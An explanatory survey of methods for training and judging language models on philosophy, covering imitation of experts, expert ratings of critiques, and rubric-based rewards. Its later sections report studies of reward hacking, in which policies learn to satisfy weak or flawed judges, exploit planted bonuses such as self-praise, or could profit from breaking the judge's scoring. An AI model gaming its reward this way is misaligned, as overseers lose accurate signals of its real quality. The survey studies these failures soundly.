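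Models can also learn from critiques of flawed answers instead of from good answers, as *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes. After one hour of training on 50,000 examples, the paper's math model matched or beat competitors trained on more than two million. GPT-4o, not a human expert, wrote the critiques. In theory the method suits philosophy well, since finding the weak premise in someone else's argument is a large part of philosophical competence, and referees' reports and published replies already contain many examples.

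The newest methods combine the two kinds of training by using expert answers to create a reward. A second model, the judge, learns to tell the expert's answers from the policy's, and the policy gets a higher reward when the judge mistakes its answer for an expert's. The judge sees only the finished answer, so the policy can reason in any way. In Cai and colleagues' version, the judge compares an expert's answer with the policy's and may declare a tie. Their method beat the best methods that don't use a checker, including plain fine-tuning, by 13.7 points on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2 points on general mathematics. Its win rate against expert poems was also 19.1 points higher, with GPT-5 deciding the winners.

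Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, went further and matched reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on multiplication, a coding puzzle and a chemistry task. On the coding puzzle, plain fine-tuning reached about 45 per cent, while the new method surpassed training on the checker when given a large enough judge and enough training. The researchers expected the judge to rely at first on superficial cues such as length, and to have to find deeper differences once the policy had matched those. They also trained a model to write abstracts for medical research grants from the title alone. Scientists found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than those of leading general-purpose models.

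The grant result is the closer parallel to philosophy, and it is less reassuring. Numbers and formulas leave little room for style, so an answer that passes for the expert's is nearly always right. A grant abstract can pass for a real one even when there is no workable project behind it. A more capable judge can make finer distinctions, but one that cannot tell why one philosopher's reply to an objection is better than another's will not train the policy to make that distinction.

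### Predicting what people would conclude after reflection

Imitating experts' offhand answers is a poor substitute for imitating the conclusions they would reach after a week of thought. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, argued that imitation is promising only if it targets slow, deliberate judgments. Such judgments take a long time to collect, so the researchers tried to predict them from a few slow judgments and many quick ones.

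They collected more than 25,000 judgments from over 800 volunteers on two tasks: estimating whether a quantity, such as a blue whale's weight, was above or below a given figure, and judging whether a politician's statement was true. Volunteers gave a probability and could then revise it twice. They first answered after 15 seconds on the first task and 30 seconds on the second, and had up to four and eight minutes in total, respectively. The table shows each predictor's mean squared error against people's final judgments, where lower is better.

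| Predictor | Estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50 per cent | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Knows the truth and assumes people are certain of it | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Best learned method, all slow training judgments available | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Same method, slow judgments removed for 97 per cent of cases | 0.114 | 0.127 |

The second row shows how much predicting people's conclusions differs from predicting the truth. A predictor given every correct answer did worse than one that always predicted 50 per cent, because people remained unsure. The last row offers some support for relying on quick judgments, since removing nearly all the slow ones reduced accuracy only slightly on political statements.

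Evans and colleagues nevertheless considered their dataset a failure. A few minutes' extra thought changed people's answers less than the researchers had hoped, and they could not distinguish differences between individuals from noise. Their best method ignored the question's wording and who was answering, and used only other people's answers to the same question, so it could not make predictions about questions nobody had yet answered. Current language models can read the question, which removes one obstacle. The larger one remains, because recording what philosophers conclude after months of reflection would take months of their time. Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, lists the collection app as discontinued.

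### Ceilings, choices and missing data

Imitation gives no reward for surpassing the expert, and the methods that use a judge make this precise. If the judge sees equal numbers of expert and policy answers, the best it can do is to assign an answer the score

p_expert / (p_expert + p_policy),

where the two terms are the probabilities that the expert and the policy would write it. An excellent argument that no expert in the collection would have produced has p_expert close to zero, so it scores close to zero. The policy does best by matching the experts, at which point every answer scores one half.

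Defenders of imitation reply that a copy can think for longer than the expert, and that a developer can give it facts the expert lacked and ask what the expert would say then. Evans and colleagues suggest that a system making thousands of careful human-like judgments per second could be superhuman in its overall results. Leong would also let copies debate or delegate to one another, and expects living advisers to grow wiser by using them. These replies are reasonable, but the results would then depend on how the copies are organized, and small errors in each copy could accumulate over thousands of steps.

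The choice of experts is subjective too. Leong answers that the direct approach involves the same subjectivity, hidden in the choice of raters, and that outsiders can at least see and dispute a list of names. Different groups could choose different advisers, and the first advisers could help identify people the developer had overlooked. This is a good defence of imitation against training on ratings, but the results still depend just as much on who is chosen. If one school of philosophy drew up the list, the advisers on it would probably suggest others from the same school.

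Leong's best suggestions for addressing the shortage of data depend on living experts. Developers could ask them to spell out steps they would normally skip, reconsider places where their views seem to conflict, and answer the questions where the model is least sure what they would say. Scholars could guess what dead thinkers would have said, and a developer could train a separate model for each major interpretation of a thinker.

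### Imitation on Newcomb's problem

A model that imitated philosophers in general would reproduce their disagreement. In the PhilPapers survey, two-boxers made up 56 per cent of those who took a side. If the training essays divided in the same proportion, and the model assigned two-boxing a probability q, its average error on the conclusion would be

−0.56 log q − 0.44 log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = 0.56. The model would do best by defending two boxes in 56 per cent of its essays. Choosing only specialists in decision theory would raise that figure without adding a new argument. A model of a single philosopher would take that philosopher's side every time, and a copy of Spencer and Wells would defend two-boxing without the usual dominance argument.

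Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right only half the time could show whether a model trained to imitate a one-boxing expert has learned more than the expert's style. A model with the expert's judgment would switch to two boxes even if none of the training essays mentioned such a predictor.

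## Having experts rate arguments instead of conclusions

A model trained to imitate philosophers learns their conclusions along with their skill, and philosophers disagree about conclusions. Cooper and colleagues therefore ask experts to read a position, which is a short text defending a view, and rate the quality of a critique of it. Experts who disagree about the position may still give the critique similar ratings, and a developer could train a model on those ratings.

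### Judging an argument in context

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. Bob could reply with cases such as the trolley problem, in which most people feel that something other than the consequences matters. Or he could point out that the theory runs into trouble when the amount of well-being is infinite.

A rater can see that both replies are sensible without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. The trolley reply is more central to the theory but always depends on intuition, while the point about infinity is less central but harder to dispute. Their value also depends on context. If Alice had said she was considering only finite cases, the point about infinity would be nearly irrelevant. If she had already discussed the trolley problem, merely repeating it would be a weak reply.

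Cooper and colleagues conclude that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially when the surrounding discussion is available, and that it is sometimes easier to judge one quality at a time. They admit that they cannot justify this theoretically. They also assume that evaluating arguments helps people reach better conclusions, reasoning that people usually consider arguments before settling on a philosophical view. This claim is weaker than the first, because people also look for arguments to support views they already hold.

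### The dataset and its rubric

The researchers collected 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. They adapted most of the positions from books, magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. To make the collection difficult for models, the researchers generated many critiques, had their best model judges rate them, and added some that the judges disagreed on. Six people gave 1,458 ratings, without being shown who or what had written each critique. A short position and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate.

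Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything the critique says is true |
| Clarity | A reader who makes an effort can tell exactly what the critique means |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique contributes to an argument |
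| Single issue | The critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality |

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how far the critique should reduce a reader's confidence in the position. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that Z follows from either, so Z is 75 per cent likely. Disproving X would cut the probability of Z by a third, to 50 per cent, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. The probability of Z should then fall by a sixth, to 62.5 per cent, which matches a direct calculation.

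Several rules in the rubric limit how much raters reward eloquence. Complaining that a position ignores "nuanced complexities" without naming any counts as dead weight. Reporting that most philosophers reject the position gets a strength score of zero, and stating an objection more confidently does not make it stronger. If a position has two equally plausible readings and the critique refutes only one, the critique should score very low. Eloquence can still affect the overall score slightly, since good writing and insight together can raise a middling critique from about 0.5 to 0.6.

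### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset is a proposed counterexample to the is-ought gap, the idea that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from purely descriptive premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The conclusion follows, and both premises look descriptive.

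One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise is only a claim about what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and anyone could confirm it by asking her, without having an opinion about the marriage.

Another critique objects to the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that people ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the argument already has an "ought" in its premises. This critique scored 0.95, 1 and 1.

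The raters gave both critiques full marks for centrality and for keeping to a single issue, found no unnecessary material in either, and scored them almost identically for clarity. But only one critique is correct, and a grader has to think about the content of each premise to tell which. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the mistaken critique 0.9 overall and praised its precision.

### Scoring a judge against the experts

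Cooper and colleagues use two formulas to measure how closely a model's ratings match an expert's. The first, the weighted pairwise ranking error, compares critiques of the same position two at a time. The model gets no penalty for a pair it ranks in the expert's order. If it reverses the order, the penalty is the difference between the expert's two scores, and if it rates the critiques equally, the penalty is half that difference. The formula averages the penalties over all the pairs for a position, then over positions.

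Suppose an expert and two models rate three critiques of one position.

| Critique | Expert | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Model 1 ties B and C, which the expert separated by 0.1, so its error is 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017. Model 2 ranks B above A, which the expert separated by 0.6, so its error is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. Without the weights, Model 2's error would be only twice Model 1's, even though Model 2 ranked a poor critique above the one good critique and Model 1 just tied two poor ones.

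The second formula, which the researchers call the custom weighted loss, uses all the scores. It is

0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue,

where each term stands for the absolute difference between the model's score and the expert's. When the expert finds a critique very unclear, only clarity and the overall score count. Centrality and strength appear as a product because raters often cannot say whether a critique makes a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one. On the mistaken Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4 differed from the main rater, Emery Cooper, by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. Its average over the dataset was 0.242.

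Mean squared error, a more familiar measure, would reward caution too much. The average overall score is a little above 0.3, and only a few of the leading models had a lower squared error than a program that always gives that average.

GPT-5 did best on both formulas, with a ranking error of 0.080 compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Stronger models generally did better, and extra reasoning before the verdict made little difference.

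### How far the experts agree

Three of the other raters scored enough critiques to be compared with Cooper's first ratings. The table shows each rater's custom weighted loss against those ratings, alongside GPT-5's loss on the same critiques. Lower loss means closer agreement.

| Second rater | Critiques | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
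| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts agreed with Cooper more closely than the model did, though not by a wide margin.

For a stricter test, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings, and more time in writing, discussing their differences. The researchers told them to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not because others disagreed. The raters' losses against the final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. Some of the raters' convergence is automatic, because each rater's final scores are part of the average. Cooper had also rechecked most of her ratings before the discussion, which alone reduced her loss from 0.123 to 0.077, so much of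 the benefit may come from rechecking rather than from discussion.

The raters agreed closely about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. This is the best direct evidence for the method, but it is a single case. Most large disagreements came from reading the texts differently or from expecting different amounts of detail, and discussion nearly always reduced them to 0.3 or less. Three large disagreements survived:

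- In one case, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.
- Another concerned the claim that poverty does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and suggests that they are equally unfree. The overall scores were 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.
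- The last concerned a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique says that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have taken this into account, and their scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70.

The example of the missing legs is an intuition pump, a story designed to make a particular answer feel right. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their own intuitions affected how they rated such stories, and that people's intuitions are often closely related to the conclusions they already hold. They found this a much smaller source of disagreement than interpretation, but allow that other raters might have produced different results. The raters were a small group, several of whom work together, so they may share habits of argument that a Kantian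 ethicist or a theologian would not. This problem is common. According to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), datasets of rated arguments tend to include little information about who the raters were, and the raters lack social diversity. Cooper and colleagues at least publish each rater's scores separately and keep the original score when someone revises it.

### Results since the paper

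The paper dates from September 2025 and tests models from that time, but the researchers did not post it until July 2026. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) describes a larger version called LMCA, with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The researchers estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85 because the human ratings are noisy.

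LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the new index, which also covers consistency and decision theory. The best model in August, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index, where the estimated maximum is 91. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers tentatively expected LMCA to start becoming less able to distinguish the best models after about another year.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid gambling with money and other resources, then used LMCA as one of their tests for side effects of the training.

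### Turning ratings into a reward

A developer could also use the ratings for training. The simplest way is to train a model as a judge and reward it for matching the experts' scores. To train a model to write arguments, the developer would build a reward model from the ratings, as in RLHF. The ranking error can't guide this training directly, because it changes in jumps, so a developer would replace it with a smooth formula such as

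−(r_A − r_B) × log(1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))),

where r is the expert's score, R is the reward model's score and the expert prefers critique A. The result shrinks as the reward model rates A further above B, and pairs that the expert separated widely count for more. Alternatively, the developer could give a capable model the rubric and a few rated critiques of a position and ask it to rate a new one. Cooper and colleagues report that this produces fairly accurate ratings.

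Both methods reward criticism, but philosophers also have to build theories. A developer could score an essay by generating many critiques of it and penalising it for the strongest one. This would favour essays that say very little, though, because vague or timid claims are hard to refute.

The greatest danger Cooper and colleagues name is that a critique's style reveals its source. In their dataset, critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong and have a recognisable style. A reward model could therefore do well by recognising the researchers' prose, and the policy would then learn to write like them. Hiding the source from raters helps only a little, because they can often guess when a language model wrote something. A developer could reduce the problem by having one model rewrite all the critiques in the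 same style before training, though this might repair or damage some of the arguments.

Cooper rated 946 of the original 951 critiques, so a reward model trained on these ratings would largely learn what she finds convincing. She is a careful rater, but a policy trained against that model for long enough could learn to exploit any mistakes she makes regularly.

Hiring more experts would be expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their model of persuasiveness on 56,283 conversations. Collecting that many expert ratings, at ten minutes each, would take nearly 9,400 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. The experts would also have to come from many schools of thought, so they would probably disagree more than this small group did.

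### Ratings on Newcomb's problem

If a position on Newcomb's problem recommended taking one box, a critique saying only that most specialists take both would have a strength of zero under the rubric. A critique showing that the author had miscalculated the expected values would score well with both one-boxers and two-boxers. The argument that the money is already in the box is harder to rate, because its strength depends on whether causal or evidential reasoning is right. Cooper and colleagues name Newcomb's problem as a case where a position may depend entirely on a contested view, so raters have to decide the question they were trying to avoid. Their separate decision theory test, described by Epoch AI, handles this by scoring only the 407 questions with correct answers. It doesn't score another 130 questions about a model's attitudes, including whether it recommends taking one box.

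### Judging whole essays

Ratings of single critiques can't show whether a model can sustain an argument over many pages. The AI Philosophy Competition asks experts to judge complete essays, to gauge AI's philosophical abilities in a way philosophers can inspect. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. People could guide the AI, but entrants had to explain their method in a separate report. Besides Chalmers and Greaves, the judges include John Hawthorne, Kenny Easwaran, Branden Fitelson and Cian Dorr. The three main prizes are worth $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. Results are due at the end of January 2027.

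AI agents could enter on their own, but each needed a human custodian to supply a real name and email address. Justin Weinberg, who edits the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, describes a message from an agent called Clips in *A Request from an AI* (2026). Clips had written an essay of about 2,300 words and was having trouble with the custodian rule.

A competition like this is more useful for testing models than for training them. A verdict on a whole essay doesn't identify for the training algorithm which step made the essay succeed or fail, and a panel of philosophers can read only a limited number of essays. The reports on method may be more valuable to developers than the rankings, because they could show whether the best essays came from a better model, more human guidance or a system that generated hundreds of drafts and kept one.

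The judges also know that they are reading work by an AI, which could make them harsher or more generous. A new prize in the philosophy of mind avoids this problem by letting authors use AI but requiring them to remove anything that would disclose whether they did (Weinberg, 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*).

Developers could collect more expert verdicts from academic journals' referee reports, but AI has already written some of these reports, as Weinberg (2026) notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*. A reward model trained on recent reports could therefore be learning partly from other models' judgments.

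Experts' standards may also change as they see more AI writing. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) summarises a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues asked 16 philosophers to assess anonymised answers and interviewed them about AI. As the philosophers became more familiar with AI, they increasingly recognised its formal competence, but distinguished this more sharply from what they considered genuine philosophical thinking. The study was small, and the philosophers may simply have learned to notice faults they had missed at first. If so, developers would have reason to discard the early ratings and collect new ones as models improve.

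## Rubrics and judge models as rewards

Experts cannot rate every answer a policy writes during training. Instead, they can write a rubric once for each question, listing what a good answer should contain, and a judge model uses it to score as many answers as needed. In many experiments, a language model also writes the rubric.

A learned reward model, like those in RLHF, gives an answer a single number, and nobody can tell from that number which qualities raised the score. A rubric's criteria are in plain words, so a philosopher can inspect them and object. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat a verifiable reward as a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion that a program can check without relying on a judge's discretion.

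### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. For each question, the procedure had five steps:

1. A stronger model read the question and a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. For a question about treating a patient whose blood was dangerously acidic, one essential criterion was that the answer recommend a particular dose over the first four hours.
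2. The policy wrote 16 answers.
3. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether each answer met each criterion.
4. The reward for an answer was the weighted share of criteria it met, Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ. Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer met the criterion and 0 if it did not. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9.
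5. The training algorithm updated the policy in the usual way, comparing each answer's reward with the group's average and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation.

In a variation, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark out of ten. This worked slightly better, but the developer could no longer see which criteria determined the mark.

### A rubric for Newcomb's problem

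Suppose a developer asks for an essay on Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, and scores the essay on the five criteria in the table below.

Two essays on Newcomb's problem recommend taking both boxes. One is sound: it defends this choice with an unusual argument and answers the objection that one-boxers end up richer, but omits the usual dominance argument because it doesn't rely on it. The other is fluent and covers all the expected points. It correctly calculates that a two-boxer can expect 11,000 dollars, but answers the objection by claiming that a clear-headed two-boxer will usually find the million too, which contradicts its own calculation.

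| Criterion | Weight | Sound essay | Fluent essay, lenient judge | Fluent essay, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates both expected values correctly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sets out the dominance argument | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sets out the expected-value argument | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Answers the best objection to its conclusion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Explains how causal and evidential theories differ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
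| Reward | 12 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The lenient judge gives the essay credit for containing a reply without checking whether the reply works, and this mistake alone reverses the ranking. The size of the gap hardly matters, because the algorithm standardises rewards within the group. If the group contained only these two essays, their standardised rewards would be +1 and −1 however close the original rewards were.

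Even the strict judge scores the essays only 0.08 apart. The developer could add a sixth criterion, with a weight of 3, that an essay meets by not contradicting itself. The sound essay would then score 0.87 and the fluent one 0.60, if the judge noticed the contradiction. But the developer has to think of this criterion before training starts.

Adding up weights also hides differences between answers. An essay that got the expected values wrong but answered the objection well would score 0.75, the same as the fluent essay under the strict judge. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model that infers an answer's quality from its pattern of verdicts, using estimates of how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one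 underlying quality, which is doubtful for essays, since an original essay can be less thorough than a dull one.

### Results on tasks without answer keys

Gunjal and colleagues tested several versions of their method on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote scoring criteria.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
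| Judge gives a mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by humans | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the researchers' tests, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy that judge. This is a harder way to explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, where the rubric method improved results by up to 7 per cent relative to training on the judge's marks alone. Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise. When the model wrote the rubric without a reference answer, the rubric lost most of its advantage over a judge that had one. Conceptual questions have no reference answers, though a strong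 published essay might serve as a substitute.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, applied a similar idea to 130,000 ordinary requests. For each request, they generated answers of varying quality and had a model list the ways an answer could fail. A judge model scored every answer 25 times on each item in the list. The researchers averaged the scores, adding a program's verdict where a program could check the item exactly, and then used preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers.

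Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a judge model that used checklists raised its score on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, from 78.1 to 84.1 per cent. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered the score to 76.1 per cent. Checklists were the only reward signal that improved the model on all five benchmarks, although training with a leading learned reward model produced a much higher score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat.

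Learned reward models remain highly competitive in open-ended chat. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained small models to reason at length before answering and rewarded only the final answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks, compared with 35.8 after the same training without the reasoning, and it outscored the much larger GPT-4o on two of them. Its scores for following instructions and recalling obscure facts were slightly lower than before training. Rubric training can involve a similar trade-off. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that Rubicon-Preview, an open model trained with rubrics as "anchors" for the reward, did better than its base model on several open-ended benchmarks and worse on instruction-following ones, though the comparison was not a controlled experiment.

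Research plans are a closer parallel to philosophical essays, because people judge them by reasoning, before anyone runs the experiment. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) used a model to extract a research goal and ten criteria from each of thousands of published papers. A frozen copy of the original policy judged the plans against these criteria, which the policy being trained could not see. For each criterion, the judge had to list any general faults in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness or an overlooked flaw, and it gave credit only if it found none.

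Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70 per cent of goals and approved 84 per cent of the criteria. Human experts took no part in the training, so their judgements are better evidence of real improvement than a benchmark marked by another model. But the experts could draw on experience of what tends to work, unlike philosophers judging a theory.

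Work on longer texts is mostly about how to produce good criteria cheaply. For research reports, Shao, Asai and colleagues (*DR Tulu*, 2025) have a model read the policy's latest answers during training and propose new criteria, then keep those on which the answers differ most. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model on human preferences to write rubrics, and its criteria led to better reports than GPT-5's criteria or general ones written by people. For short stories, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a capable model to write a rubric that helps a weak grader reproduce an expert evaluator's scores. A philosophy department could use this technique to turn a few hundred expert ratings into a rubric for a cheap judge.

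### Errors that judge models make

Judge models tend to overrate answers that come first, run long, sound confident or resemble their own writing. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) estimates the effect at roughly 5 to 15 per cent for order, 10 to 20 per cent for length, and 10 to 25 per cent for answers from the judge's own model family. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) also lists a tendency to side with the majority, and cites earlier work in which invented references swayed both judge models and people. A judge model could therefore overrate an essay on free will that cited nonexistent papers and reported that most philosophers agreed with it.

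Researchers measure such errors by changing one feature of an answer and keeping the rest the same. They might show the judge the same two answers in both orders, or the same text with and without headings, and record how often the verdict changes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) explains that without known correct verdicts, researchers cannot tell a biased judgment from one that was simply wrong. For conceptual questions, the closest thing to a correct verdict is a set of expert ratings like Cooper and colleagues'.

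*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine countermeasures against bias on five judge models. The order of the answers had an effect of at most 0.04, while the effect of style ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of text with headings and bullet points over plain prose. This bias would be a problem when judging philosophy, where most good writing is plain prose. The best combination of judge and countermeasure agreed with the reference verdicts 71.0 per cent of the time.

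Length is the easiest bias to limit directly. The research plans in Goel and colleagues' early experiments grew much longer during training, partly because a longer plan has more chances to meet a criterion. The researchers therefore penalised any final plan above a fixed length, but set no limit on the length of the model's reasoning.

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a test of moral reasoning, adjusted for length by dividing each model's score by the average number of characters in its answers and multiplying by 1,000. Before this adjustment, the largest model came first in none of the five model families tested, and afterwards it came first in four. Such a strong length penalty might do harm in philosophy, because answering an objection properly takes space. Rubric training also doesn't always make answers longer. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the average rubric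 score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while answers became a third shorter.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

In 2026, several groups tested whether policies learn to satisfy rubrics without improving. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The researchers measured how much of the credit on criteria the policy had only just started to satisfy, according to its training judge, all three leading models rejected.

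With the weak judge, the rejected share in medicine rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions:

- giving full credit for part of a compound criterion;
- crediting a claim that the answer implied but never made;
- accepting a related topic in place of the specific point.

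A judge that made the last of these mistakes would credit an essay on Newcomb's problem for answering an objection that it only mentioned.

A better judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The three leading models compared the medical policy's answers before and after training with the stronger judge. They favoured the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but the original model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

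About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent rewarded avoiding faults. People can list what an answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it might mislead. The evidence is limited because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once and models made the final comparisons.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar turning point when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The model's score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72 per cent. To counter this, they ignore a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut earns a reward every time. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's score late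 in training from 50.4 to as much as 57.4 per cent. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in a judge to see how a policy finds them. They gave the policy a bonus for using certain words, a certain format or phrases of blessing, or for praising its own answer. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

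Exploitation started sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers. On an instruction-following task, the policy was exploiting the favoured words by step 116 and self-praise by step 478. If the same holds for philosophy, a policy would start exploiting a reward for clear, confident prose early, because good reasoners often write that way.

Some researchers try to repair the rubrics instead. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes correcting defects in the rubrics before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) describes revising the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. Ordinary software can also make the reward exploitable. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes a system that gives an answer a reward of 0.4 if the judge fails to return a valid score. An answer that deserved 0.2 would therefore get a higher reward if its text kept the judge from returning a valid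 score.

### Do rubrics suit philosophy?

The argument for rubric rewards has three premises: that good work can be broken into criteria, that a judge can assess each criterion separately, and that the judge stays reliable as the policy improves. The first two hold fairly well for medicine and instruction following, but all three are harder to satisfy for philosophical writing.

MoReBench offers the best evidence that criteria can capture good reasoning on questions without agreed answers. Chiu and colleagues had 53 experts in moral philosophy write 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. To test the rubrics, other experts wrote short analyses of 30 dilemmas at three levels of quality, and the scores distinguished the levels. High-quality analyses that argued for opposite conclusions averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance, so a rubric can reward reasoning without favouring a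 conclusion.

But experts' lists are incomplete. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had 11 models write their own rubrics for the same dilemmas. Even in a sample of 100 cases chosen because the human lists seemed to have the most distinctive content, considerations unique to the models' lists outnumbered those unique to the human lists by more than two to one. Many of the models' additions concerned general good practice, such as separating facts from assumptions, and philosophers could dispute whether these are moral considerations.

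A rubric gives no credit for an objection that its author didn't think of, and it doesn't penalize essays that miss that objection. The most original essay in a group may therefore get the lowest reward.

More general criteria avoid penalising a good essay that takes an unexpected route, but they separate answers less well. Zhu and Lazar judged 44 per cent of the human criteria too specific and had models rewrite them, after which the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. On the rewritten rubrics, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. A criterion that nearly every answer meets gives almost no signal for training a policy.

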